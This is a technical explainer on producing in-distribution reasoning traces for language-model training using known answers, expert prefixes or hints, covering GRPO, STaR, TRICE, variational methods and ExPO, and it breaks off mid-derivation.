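# Generating in-distribution reasoning traces with known answers, partial expert solutions and hints

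## What it means for a reasoning trace to be in-distribution

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or a rationale, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers improve models at mathematics, programming and science largely by training them on good traces. These are scarce for problems the model cannot solve, where they would help most, because the model produces no correct traces to learn from. A human expert can supply a solution, but it is often so unlike the model's own writing that training on it helps little or even does harm. Since 2022, researchers have tried putting some help into the prompt, such as the correct answer, the opening of an expert's solution or a hint, and letting the model write the reasoning itself. They want a trace that is correct and also *in-distribution*, meaning reasonably probable under the current model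 when the prompt contains only the original problem.

### Policies, rollouts and ways of training

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

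Researchers who view the model as a probability distribution over responses call it a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A *rollout* is one complete response drawn from the policy, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) takes prompts paired with target responses and adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the target response more probable. The target can come from a person, another model or the model itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) takes two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline.

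*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) trains a model on its own rollouts, so it needs no target text. The model writes a group of rollouts for one problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0 based on its final answer. Training then makes the rollouts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over samples y from P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. Developers often add it to the training objective as a penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point.

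Training data are *on-policy* when the model being trained generates them in its current state, from the prompt used for the update. Data from another model, a person or a different prompt are *off-policy*.

### Why GRPO stalls on hard problems

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of rollout i, its *advantage*, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

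where G is the size of the group, rᵢ is the reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward, std is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage multiplies the rollout's contribution to the update. If all G rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the problem teaches the model nothing. The same happens when all G rollouts succeed, though less is lost there.

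Suppose each rollout succeeds with probability p. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

s(p; G) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, this probability is 99.2% at p = 0.5 and 7.7% at p = 0.01. For small p it is close to G × p, so with a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 yields any signal. Doubling the number of rollouts only about doubles that chance.

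Such problems are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on a standard collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Even with 32 attempts and a budget of 16,000 tokens, the model produced a correct rollout on fewer than half of them. Several common training recipes discard the unsolved problems. Keeping them can be worse if the objective includes a KL penalty because, as *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out, the penalty is then the only term left and the model can regress.

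### How probable is a trace?

Being in-distribution is a matter of degree, because ordinary sampling gives almost every string some chance of appearing. The degree depends on what one measures.

The most obvious measure is the probability of the whole sequence. Multiplying many token probabilities is unwieldy, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A token's negative log-probability is its *surprisal*, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.74 has a surprisal of about 0.3 nats, and one with probability 0.14 has a surprisal of about 2 nats.

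A step-by-step trace of 1,000 tokens, at an average of 0.3 nats per token, has a log-probability of −300. An expert's 20-token solution to the same problem, at 2 nats per token, has a log-probability of −40. The expert's solution is therefore e^260 times more probable as a sequence, although the model would probably not have chosen almost any of its tokens. Sequence probability strongly favors short solutions. Zhou and colleagues use it to rank two responses to a question, which is safe only when the responses have similar lengths.

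Average surprisal per token removes the effect of length and reverses the ranking. It better matches the intuitive idea of what the model typically writes. Suppose the model's own rollouts on the problem run to about 1,000 tokens at 0.3 nats each. Each rollout has a probability near e^−300, but there are roughly e^300 of them, and together they account for nearly all the probability. The terse solution has a probability of e^−40, or about four in a billion billion, which is far higher than that of any one long rollout but still too low for anyone to ever see the model produce it. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but no one should expect to see it.

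Average per-token surprisal can also mislead. If a text keeps repeating one sentence, its average soon falls close to zero, well below that of the model's normal writing, but the text is no more typical. An ordinary average can also include very improbable tokens. In a 1,000-token trace with a total surprisal of 300 nats, half the total may come from ten tokens at 15 nats each. A token at 15 nats has a probability of about three in ten million, so the model would almost never produce all ten unaided. This matters for traces that a model writes with the answer in view, because the improbable step may be the one it took from the answer.

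The most defensible reading of the definition is therefore that a trace is in-distribution if its surprisal is similar to that of the policy's own rollouts for the same problem, both on average and at the most surprising tokens. Most experiments report only average surprisal, its exponential (*perplexity*), or the training loss at the start of fine-tuning, which for SFT is the average surprisal of the targets.

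### Fit and learning

One practical reason to use in-distribution traces is that training on expert solutions can make a model worse. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, attribute this to experts writing for human readers. Experts skip steps that such readers can fill in, and they leave out the false starts and corrections that reasoning models produce on the way to an answer. Mendes and colleagues collected 417 problems from an American mathematics competition that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and fine-tuned the model on human solutions to them. The model then did worse on three benchmarks of competition mathematics than it had before training. It also did worse after training on explanations it had written itself, given only the final answer. These explanations fit the model's distribution better, but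 it could not construct valid reasoning for such hard problems even when it had the answer.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, separate fit from correctness more directly. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write solutions to the training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on each group. They also made a set of thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with the correct ones in varying proportions.

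| Training data | Loss at the start | Best accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model-written, right answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 0.58 | 19% |
| Model-written, one quarter thoroughly flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| Model-written, all thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

Training on model-written solutions with wrong answers gave higher accuracy than training on correct human ones, apparently because many of the steps were sound and all of them were close to the small model's own style. The last row shows the limit of this effect. Those traces had about the same starting loss as the others, but training on them gave half the accuracy of training on human solutions.

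Chandra and colleagues also asked the larger model to paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for the 2B model and from 30% to 37% for a 9B model, but perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. Either small differences in fit matter a lot, or the paraphrases improved the data in a way that perplexity does not measure.

Several papers from 2026 compare foreign reasoning with reasoning in the learner's own style. One of them, *Hint Tuning*, found that traces from the target model gave better results than traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

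*Weasel* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's traces can make it worse. Its remedy is to keep the expert's actions and have the model being trained write its own reasoning for each one.

In a similar exchange, *TraceForge* (2026) replaced a teacher's own reasoning with reasoning in the style of the student's model family, which added 3.7 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ and 7.1 on another, MBPP+. When a second teacher's answers were kept fixed and only the source of the reasoning changed, the scores were 59.15 and 60.05 with family-style traces, against 3.66 and 6.61 without them. Scores that low suggest that training failed altogether, so the gains of 3.7 and 7.1 points are probably a better guide to the usual size of the effect.

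A closer fit is not always better, because a model learns little from a trace it would have written anyway. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's traces. In one comparison of six teachers, the student Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.6 when trained on the traces with the lowest average surprisal (0.55 per token) and 42.7 when trained on those with the highest (1.36). It scored best, 52.0, when trained on traces at 0.65. Across all five students, the correlation between average surprisal and later performance had a mean strength of only 0.49.

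Yang and colleagues found a much better predictor by also using each token's *rank*, its place in the student's list of candidate tokens ordered by probability. They cap the ranks at 100, add them up over the trace and divide by the total surprisal. A low ratio marks a trace whose tokens are improbable in absolute terms but still near the top of the list. The ratio had a correlation of 0.86 with performance. When they used it to pick one of 33 traces for each problem, Qwen3-14B scored 78.6, compared with 73.4 when they picked the trace with the lowest surprisal and 70.2 when they picked at random. The evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics and from students with no earlier training in reasoning.

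A small experiment in *π²* (2026) also supports this. Training GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces for a new set of questions raised its average score from 37.95 to 42.35 when it reasoned briefly. Its score did not improve when it reasoned at length, presumably because the traces contained nothing new to it.

### Fit and forgetting

How well reasoning traces fit a model's distribution also affects how much the model forgets. Training on a new task tends to erode older skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO under many settings, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When models performed equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept far more of their older skills.

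The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a simple curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For language models the figure was 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested which feature of GRPO keeps the divergence small, and found that it was the use of the model's own outputs rather than the penalty for wrong answers. A variant trained only on the model's own correct rollouts, with no penalty for wrong ones, behaved like GRPO, while a method that penalized wrong answers but took all its examples from elsewhere behaved like SFT.

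Part of the explanation is mathematical. Take a policy's rollouts on a problem and keep only the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that always give a correct answer, the resulting one, π✓, has the smallest KL divergence from the policy. The reason fits on one line. If the policy succeeds with probability p, then for any always-correct distribution Q

KL(Q‖π) = KL(Q‖π✓) + log(1/p)

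and the first term on the right vanishes only when Q is π✓. The second term is the unavoidable price of the problem's difficulty: 0.7 nats at p = 0.5 and 4.6 nats at p = 0.01. The first is the extra price of learning from solutions unlike the model's own correct ones. Help in the prompt can add to that extra price, because it changes which correct solutions the model writes.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirms the contrast on other models. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a stronger model's responses raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. GRPO raised the task score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. However, SFT on correct responses that the model had written before training began also caused severe forgetting. A smaller Llama model trained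 this way on the same task lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the stronger model's responses. Having the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of this forgetting. A trace that is in-distribution when training begins can therefore become out-of-distribution as the policy changes.

The role of KL divergence is less settled than the advantage of fresh on-policy data. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text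 models on a sequence of recent tasks and found serious forgetting under reinforcement learning too. In their analysis, the limit on forgetting depends on divergence on prompts from the *old* tasks, and divergence on the new task is a usable substitute only when the tasks are similar.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests one way that training on correct but out-of-distribution text could do damage. In a very simple model of classification, SFT fits the style of the demonstrations as well as their content, and fitting the style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Whether this also happens in large language models is an open question.

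### Help, and the two prompts of a trace

Training on a trace that a model wrote with help involves two prompts. The *sampling prompt* is the text the model receives when it writes the trace. The *training prompt* is the text that precedes the trace when training changes the trace's probability. In ordinary GRPO, both are the problem alone. When the sampling prompt also contains help, the developer has to decide whether the training prompt should contain it too.

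Removing the help from the prompt trains the model directly for the situation in which people will use it. But the trace is then off-policy, even though the same model wrote it, and it may be very improbable given the problem alone. Keeping the help makes the update on-policy, which Xia and colleagues describe as a principle common to many methods that use hints in reinforcement learning. However, this directly improves the model's behaviour *with* the help, and the gain has to carry over to the bare problem. Xia and colleagues use the term *hint reliance* for the gap between the two conditions, measured as the log-probability of the trace with the hint minus its log-probability without it.

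The help itself is *privileged information*, meaning anything available in training and absent in use, and it takes three main forms:

- **The answer.** The model receives the final result and writes reasoning that leads to it, a procedure known as *rationalization*. Every token of the reasoning is the model's own, but the answer gives no guidance about the route.
- **An expert prefix.** The model receives the opening of a solution by a human or a stronger model and continues from there. The developer can adjust the amount of help by lengthening or shortening the prefix.
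- **A hint.** The model receives added text that helps with the problem, such as the name of a useful theorem or a suggested strategy, and writes the whole solution itself.

Stronger help makes success more likely. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes both correct and incorrect ones rises from 7.7% to 99.2%, so GRPO again has nonzero advantages to learn from. But stronger help also tends to produce traces that the model would hardly ever write without it. If the prompt contains a complete solution, the model can copy it. Every rollout is then correct, so the advantages are all zero, and the trace is the expert's text, which is as hard to learn from as it was at the start.

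## STaR: explaining an answer that is already known

The final answer is the easiest help to provide, because most problem sets include answers but few include reasoning. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that later work on answer-guided reasoning builds on.

### The loop

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a large set of problems with answers, and about ten worked examples with written rationales. The examples go at the start of every prompt so that the model imitates their format, a technique called *few-shot prompting*. Each round then runs as follows.

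1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every problem, choosing the most probable token at each step.
2. The developer keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the developer marks the correct answer in the prompt, and the model writes a new rationale and answer.
4. The developer keeps the new rationales that end in the marked answer, and deletes the mark from the prompt.
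5. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything kept in this round.

The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round, and the process repeats until accuracy stops rising. Each fine-tuning run starts from the original model, which reduces overfitting.

Without rationalization, the model would train only on problems it could already solve, and after some rounds it would stop solving new ones. With the mark deleted, the model trains as if it had written the explanation without help.

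In one worked example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The choices are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. The rationalization prompt has the word "CORRECT" beside "grocery cart". The rationale that follows is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart "makes the most sense for holding grocery items". The ordinary version of the prompt uses the same rationale, which never mentions the mark. After a few examples like this, the model receives a new question with its answer marked and writes an explanation in the same manner, which can read as if the model had not been given the answer.

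Later descriptions of STaR sometimes omit rationalization. For example, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR as sampling rationales and filtering them by their answers.

### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their first task was adding two numbers of up to five digits with a *scratchpad*, a rationale that works through the sum digit by digit. From worked examples alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of sums of two-digit numbers right. After one round with rationalization, it got 32% right. Without rationalization, it learned in stages, generally doing badly on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. STaR reached an overall accuracy of 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J fine-tuned on 10,000 sums without scratchpads.

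The answer is unusually informative in this task because the scratchpad spells out the digits of the sum as they accumulate, so a model given the sum already has much of the text it needs to write. The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
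| Fine-tuned to answer without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The result on CommonsenseQA was close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. STaR trained on 86.7% of the available problems with rationalization and 69.7% without it. Of that 86.7%, the model solved 78.2 points unaided and rationalized the other 8.5, so training on explanations of hard questions seems to have helped it solve more of them by itself. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of those explanations from the effect of having more data.

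Keeping the worked examples in the prompts during fine-tuning mattered about as much as rationalization. The runs in the table kept them. Runs that left them out reached 60.9% accuracy without rationalization and 69.9% with it. Rationalization therefore added 9.0 points when the examples were left out and 3.7 when they were kept, while keeping the examples added 7.9 points in the runs without rationalization.

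On GSM8K, the gain of 0.6 points is about eight of the 1,319 test problems, and the run with rationalization had ten more rounds of training. Rationalization also supplied only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37 out of 7,473. It is hard to infer the steps of a word problem from its final number, which probably explains why GPT-J could seldom use that number. These results are not evidence that rationalization helps with mathematics. The arithmetic comparison is also flawed because the version with rationalization began with a longer first round of training, which caused the other version to overfit.

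### Correct answers from poor reasoning

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps bad arguments that reach the correct one. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples from CommonsenseQA. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that the answer must be something one would get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer was therefore increased knowledge. When asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home, it wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer was therefore a tree.

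The problem is worst on tasks where guessing often succeeds. A random guess is right 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA and half the time on yes-or-no questions. Zelikman and colleagues considered such tasks a serious limitation and left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

As a simple alternative to rationalization, the STaR paper also tests sampling more attempts at a higher *temperature*, which makes improbable tokens more common. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained without rationalization. More samples produced more correct answers, but many of them followed from incorrect reasoning. In arithmetic, the scratchpads gradually became meaningless.

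Another failure shows why the answer should be removed from the training prompt. In some experiments the model slowly lost its ability to rationalize, so Zelikman and colleagues left the marked answers in some of its training examples. The model then learned that the final answer always matches the marked one. One question asks where Billy might have been if he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the dataset's answer is a train station. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then gave "train station" as its answer.

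### The posterior over rationales

Probability theory offers a precise account of which rationales a method like STaR ought to train on. Let x be the problem, r the rationale and y the correct final answer. The model first writes r and then an answer, so its chance of being right is a sum over all the rationales it might write:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Statisticians call r a *latent variable*, because the data include the problem and the answer but not the reasoning between them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each rationale once the answer is known:

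p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

This is the *posterior*, and p(r | x) is the *prior*. A rationale has a high posterior probability if the model is likely to write it unaided and it is likely to lead to the right answer. If every rationale fully determines the answer, p(y | x, r) is always 0 or 1, and the posterior consists of the model's own correct rollouts in their original proportions. This distribution is π✓, the always-correct distribution closest to the policy, so it is an ideal source of in-distribution traces.

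Even perfect sampling from the posterior over rationales, given the correct answer, would not guarantee sound reasoning when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose that on a hard five-choice question a model writes a sound rationale 1% of the time and always gets the answer right when it does. Half the time it writes something vague and picks an answer at random, and otherwise it writes a rationale for a wrong choice. Vague rationales that reach the right answer then make up 10% of all samples, so only one in 11 samples from the posterior is sound. If the answer is instead a number that a vague rationale reaches once in a thousand tries, about 95% of posterior samples are sound.

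In principle, one can draw from the posterior by sampling rationales from the problem alone and keeping those that reach the correct answer, a procedure known as *rejection sampling*. This takes 1/p(y | x) attempts on average, which is impractical for the hard problems that matter here. Rationalization instead makes a single attempt with the answer in the model's prompt. Zelikman and colleagues write the distribution it samples from as p(r | x, y), the same symbol as the posterior, but the two distributions are different. The posterior is calculated by Bayes' rule from the model's behavior without the answer. The answer-prompted model, written q(r | x, y) from here on, is the distribution of rationales the network produces when the answer is in its prompt, and nothing in its training ensures that this matches the posterior.

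The difference is measurable. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

log p(r | x, y) − log p(r | x) = log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x) ≤ log(1/p(y | x))

The left side is the hint reliance of a rationale when the hint is the answer and the sampler is exact. On a problem with a success rate of 1%, it can't exceed 4.6 nats for the whole rationale, however long that is. An answer-prompted model has no such limit. If the answer raises the log-probability of each token in a 1,000-token rationale by an average of 0.05 nats, the total is 50 nats, and the posterior would almost never produce that rationale.

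Opinions differ on how much this gap matters. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) argues that a sufficiently pretrained model approximates the posterior without extra training when the answer is placed before the reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats the gap as the main source of mismatch between training and use, and reports that telling the model to ignore the answer strengthens the answer's influence.

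### TRICE: sampling from the posterior

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, tried to sample from the posterior itself. Their objective is the average of log p(y | x) over the training problems, and its gradient is

∇ log p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x, y) × ∇ log p(r | x)

assuming that each rationale settles its answer. In words, one should draw rationales from the posterior and make them more probable given the problem alone. This is STaR's final step with a different source of rationales.

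The logarithm also gives hard problems more relative weight. STaR roughly follows the gradient of p(y | x) instead, which equals p(y | x) × ∇ log p(y | x). A problem with a 1% success rate therefore gets one fiftieth of the weight of a problem with a 50% success rate, and Phan and colleagues argue that this leads the model to give up on hard problems. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a milder form of the same bias for GRPO, where the weight is √(p/(1 − p)) and the harder of these two problems gets about one tenth of the weight of the easier one.

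Phan and colleagues first trained a *guide*, a version of the model that is given the answer, alongside the model that is not. They weighted each of the guide's rationales by p(r | x)/q(r | x, y) to correct for the difference between the two. This often led to empty rationales, because each token to which the two models assign different probabilities tends to lower the weight. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but the guide then copied the unaided model almost word for word and added the correct answer at the end. In one example, it calculated that a house renovation had made a loss of $10,000 but gave the answer as $70,000. In one run, the KL divergence between the guide and the unaided model was 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer. The total is far above what an exact posterior would give, even on a problem with a success rate of 1%.

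The eventual method, TRICE, has no trained guide. It keeps one rationale in memory for each problem. At every training step, the model writes a new rationale from the problem alone, which replaces the old one if it is correct. The model trains on whichever correct rationale is in memory, and skips the problem if there is none. This is a simple case of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by repeatedly proposing changes and accepting some of them. If the model changed slowly enough, the rationales in memory would come to follow the posterior. A refined version also lowers the probability of new rationales that turn out wrong, with a weight that grows with the model's success rate. This makes the gradient less noisy.

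The experiments used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and trained only a short sequence of numerical vectors placed before the prompt. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, when the methods started from rationales written by the model.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts per problem | 64.6% | 77.9% |
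| TRICE, correct rationales only | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE, also using incorrect rationales | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE beat STaR by a wide margin on both. On GSM8K, it also beat training on human-written rationales, which gave 58.6%. Rejection sampling scored three points higher than TRICE on GSM8K, although Phan and colleagues present TRICE as the better method. These results suggest that sampling fresh rationales from the unaided model worked better than STaR, and that the choice of sampling method mattered less.

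Even the comparison with STaR does not isolate the effect of rationalization. STaR trains many times on one fixed set of rationales, and each task in BIG-Bench Hard had only about 150 training problems. By the end, STaR had nearly memorized its rationales on most tasks, so it was likely to repeat them in the next round. TRICE samples at a temperature of 1, which Zelikman and colleagues would have expected to hurt. Phan and colleagues saw some correct answers with bad reasoning, but on most tasks these did not prevent improvement, perhaps because PaLM 2 was already a much stronger model than GPT-J.

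More direct evidence comes from the rationales that TRICE puts in memory at the start. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model wrote them with the answer in its prompt. On GSM8K, this led to slower learning and worse final results than starting from unaided attempts, so Phan and colleagues stopped doing it there. On the hardest problems, however, the model never succeeds unaided, so nothing replaces the first rationale in memory, and the model either trains on a rationalization or learns nothing from the problem.

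### Variational methods

Several later methods go back to a model that sees the answer and try to pull it closer to the posterior. They rely on *variational inference*, which replaces a distribution that is hard to sample with an easier one and then improves the approximation. For any q,

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, r)] − KL(q(r | x, y) ‖ p(r | x))

where E_q is the average over rationales drawn from q. The right side is the *evidence lower bound*. Its first term is high when q's rationales lead to the correct answer. The second term is the average hint reliance of those rationales. The bound thus combines correctness and fit in one number, and it falls short of log p(y | x) by exactly the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

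*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model in both roles. The researchers began with 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, had failed in eight attempts. When they gave it the answers, for more than half of the questions it wrote reasoning that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of any sign that the writer knew the answer. They also prove that conditioning on the answer raises the expected quality of a rationale, but the proof is for the exact posterior and applies to a prompted model only as far as the model approximates that posterior.

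RAVR prompts the model to write a first-person monologue as if seeing the problem for the first time, with no hint that it has already seen the answer. A rationale's reward is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the reference answer above the average for unaided rationales, or zero if it does not. A KL term draws the unaided and answer-prompted distributions together, with more weight on rationales with higher rewards. The model also trains on unaided rationales throughout.

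RAVR produced modest gains over GRPO on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. After training on a general set of questions, the model averaged 44.8% over six benchmarks with RAVR and 43.5% with GRPO. After training on mathematics, it averaged 45.0% with RAVR, 43.3% with GRPO and 44.3% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems with uniform results. The largest single gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where RAVR scored 40.9% and GRPO 35.0% after general training. After mathematical training, RAVR scored slightly below DAPO on the same benchmark.

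Lin and colleagues tested the method with parts removed. Leaving out the unaided rationales worsened the results, especially in mathematics, and leaving out the instruction to think aloud often made training unstable. Removing the KL term slightly improved the results in mathematics. This fits the theory poorly, since the KL term should transfer what the model learns when it sees the answer to cases where it sees only the problem.

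Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, explain why that transfer might be unreliable. The KL term in the bound penalizes q for putting probability on text the unaided model would hardly ever write, but it does not make q cover everything that model does write, so training on q's rationales can leave parts of the model's ordinary behavior untouched. For each training example, their method randomly chooses whether the model writes its reasoning before or after seeing the answer, then reweights the samples so that training improves an equal mixture of the two distributions. It improved on the base model by 12.4% and on the best competing method that needs no answer checker by 2.3%.

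Zhou, Liu and colleagues found in pilot experiments that training q to maximize the bound worked poorly, and they suspected that q was taking shortcuts such as leaking the answer into the reasoning. They therefore swapped the two distributions in the KL divergence between q and the posterior. The unaided model writes several rationales, and q learns to reproduce them with the answer in its prompt, with more weight on those that more often lead to a correct answer. When the unaided model never solves a problem, q has no successful rationales to reproduce and has to generalize from easier problems.

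Once trained, q writes eight rationales for each problem. Each receives the weight

(p(r | x) / q(r | x, y))^(1/length) × (share of correct answers that follow from r)

The first factor falls as hint reliance per token rises. Averaging per token keeps the weights stable over thousands of tokens and avoids the direct penalty on length that produced the empty rationales in Phan and colleagues' experiments, but it introduces some bias. The final model trains on the highest-weighted rationale for each problem together with an existing one by a stronger model, so the method needs existing rationales as well as answers.

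With Qwen3-4B-Base, this gave an average of 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for training on the stronger models' rationales only. On science, programming and general knowledge, the average was 46.1%, compared with 40.4%. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure without putting the answer in q's prompt, the mathematics average fell to 48.2%, which is lower than with the stronger models' rationales only.

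## ExPO: self-explanations as positive examples in reinforcement learning

STaR only trains a model to imitate reasoning. DPO and GRPO also use failed attempts, which they make less probable, but if the model never solves a problem, they have no successful attempt to make more probable. ExPO (Self-Explanation Policy Optimization) fills this gap with rationalizations, which Zhou and colleagues call *self-explanations*. Each self-explanation serves as a *positive example*, a response that training makes more probable when the prompt contains only the problem. Zhou and colleagues developed this procedure independently and later noticed its resemblance to STaR.

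A model learns little from failed attempts alone. Suppose it gives one wrong solution 60% of the time, another wrong solution 39.9% of the time and the correct solution 0.1% of the time. If training halves the probability of the first, the freed 30 percentage points are split between the other two in proportion to their original probabilities. The second wrong solution rises to 69.8% and the correct one to only 0.175%.

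### Two properties of a useful trace

Let x again be the problem, r the reasoning and y the correct answer. In ExPO, the first property a positive example should have is being *in-distribution*. Of two responses to the same problem, the one with the higher probability under the current policy is more in-distribution. In practice, Zhou and colleagues want the example's probability to be well above zero and not too far below that of the most probable response.

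The second property is a *positive learning signal*. Reasoning r₁ is a better example than r₂ if it makes the correct answer more probable:

p(y | x, r₁) > p(y | x, r₂)

When two attempts both end in wrong answers, the one whose reasoning is more likely to lead to the correct answer ranks higher. This is because the model's success rate is the sum over all reasoning r of p(r | x) × p(y | x, r). If r₁ leads to the correct answer 60% of the time and r₂ does so 20% of the time, moving one percentage point of probability from r₂ to r₁ raises the success rate by 0.4 points.

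Neither property requires valid reasoning. A trace that just asserts the correct answer satisfies the second property very well, because it makes that answer almost certain. The first property offers some protection, since models rarely answer a mathematics problem without showing working. But plausible, flawed working can still satisfy both.

The two properties also conflict. Unaided attempts fit the policy best but rarely lead to the right answer, while expert solutions reliably lead to it but fit badly. Zhou and colleagues present self-explanations as a compromise that fits better than expert solutions and is more likely to reach the answer than unaided attempts. Some loss of fit is unavoidable on problems the model seldom solves. The properties do not depend on the kind of help, and Zhou and colleagues note that a model could also produce suitable traces from part of an expert's solution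 or from a hint.

### The gradient argument for fit

To justify the first property, Zhou and colleagues estimate how much a single training step on one trace improves the model's success rate. Write π_t for the probability of a complete trace t given the problem, R_t for its reward (1 if correct, 0 if not) and g_t for the gradient of log π_t, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to make t more probable. The success rate and its gradient are

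J = Σ_t π_t R_t

∇J = Σ_t π_t R_t g_t

A training step on a trace s moves the parameters by ηw × g_s, where η is the step size and w is a weight, positive for a positive example. If the step is small, the change in the success rate is approximately the inner product of ∇J with this movement. It has two parts:

ΔJ ≈ ηw × (T₁ + T₂)

T₁ = π_s R_s ‖g_s‖²

T₂ = Σ_{t≠s} π_t R_t ⟨g_t, g_s⟩

T₁ is the direct effect, where the model succeeds more often because s has become more probable. T₂ is the indirect effect through all other correct traces. The inner product ⟨g_t, g_s⟩ is positive when a training step that makes s more probable also makes t more probable.

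T₁ contains the factor π_s, so it is small for an improbable trace. If T₂ were also negligible for such traces, training on them would achieve little. Zhou and colleagues try to establish this with their Lemma 1, which uses a simplified model. Each trace has its own score, the scores determine the probabilities, and the gradients of different scores are perpendicular and have the same squared length C. Then

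⟨g_t, g_s⟩ = C × (Σ_u π_u² − π_s − π_t)

and the derivative of this expression with respect to π_s, with the other probabilities held fixed, is C(2π_s − 1).

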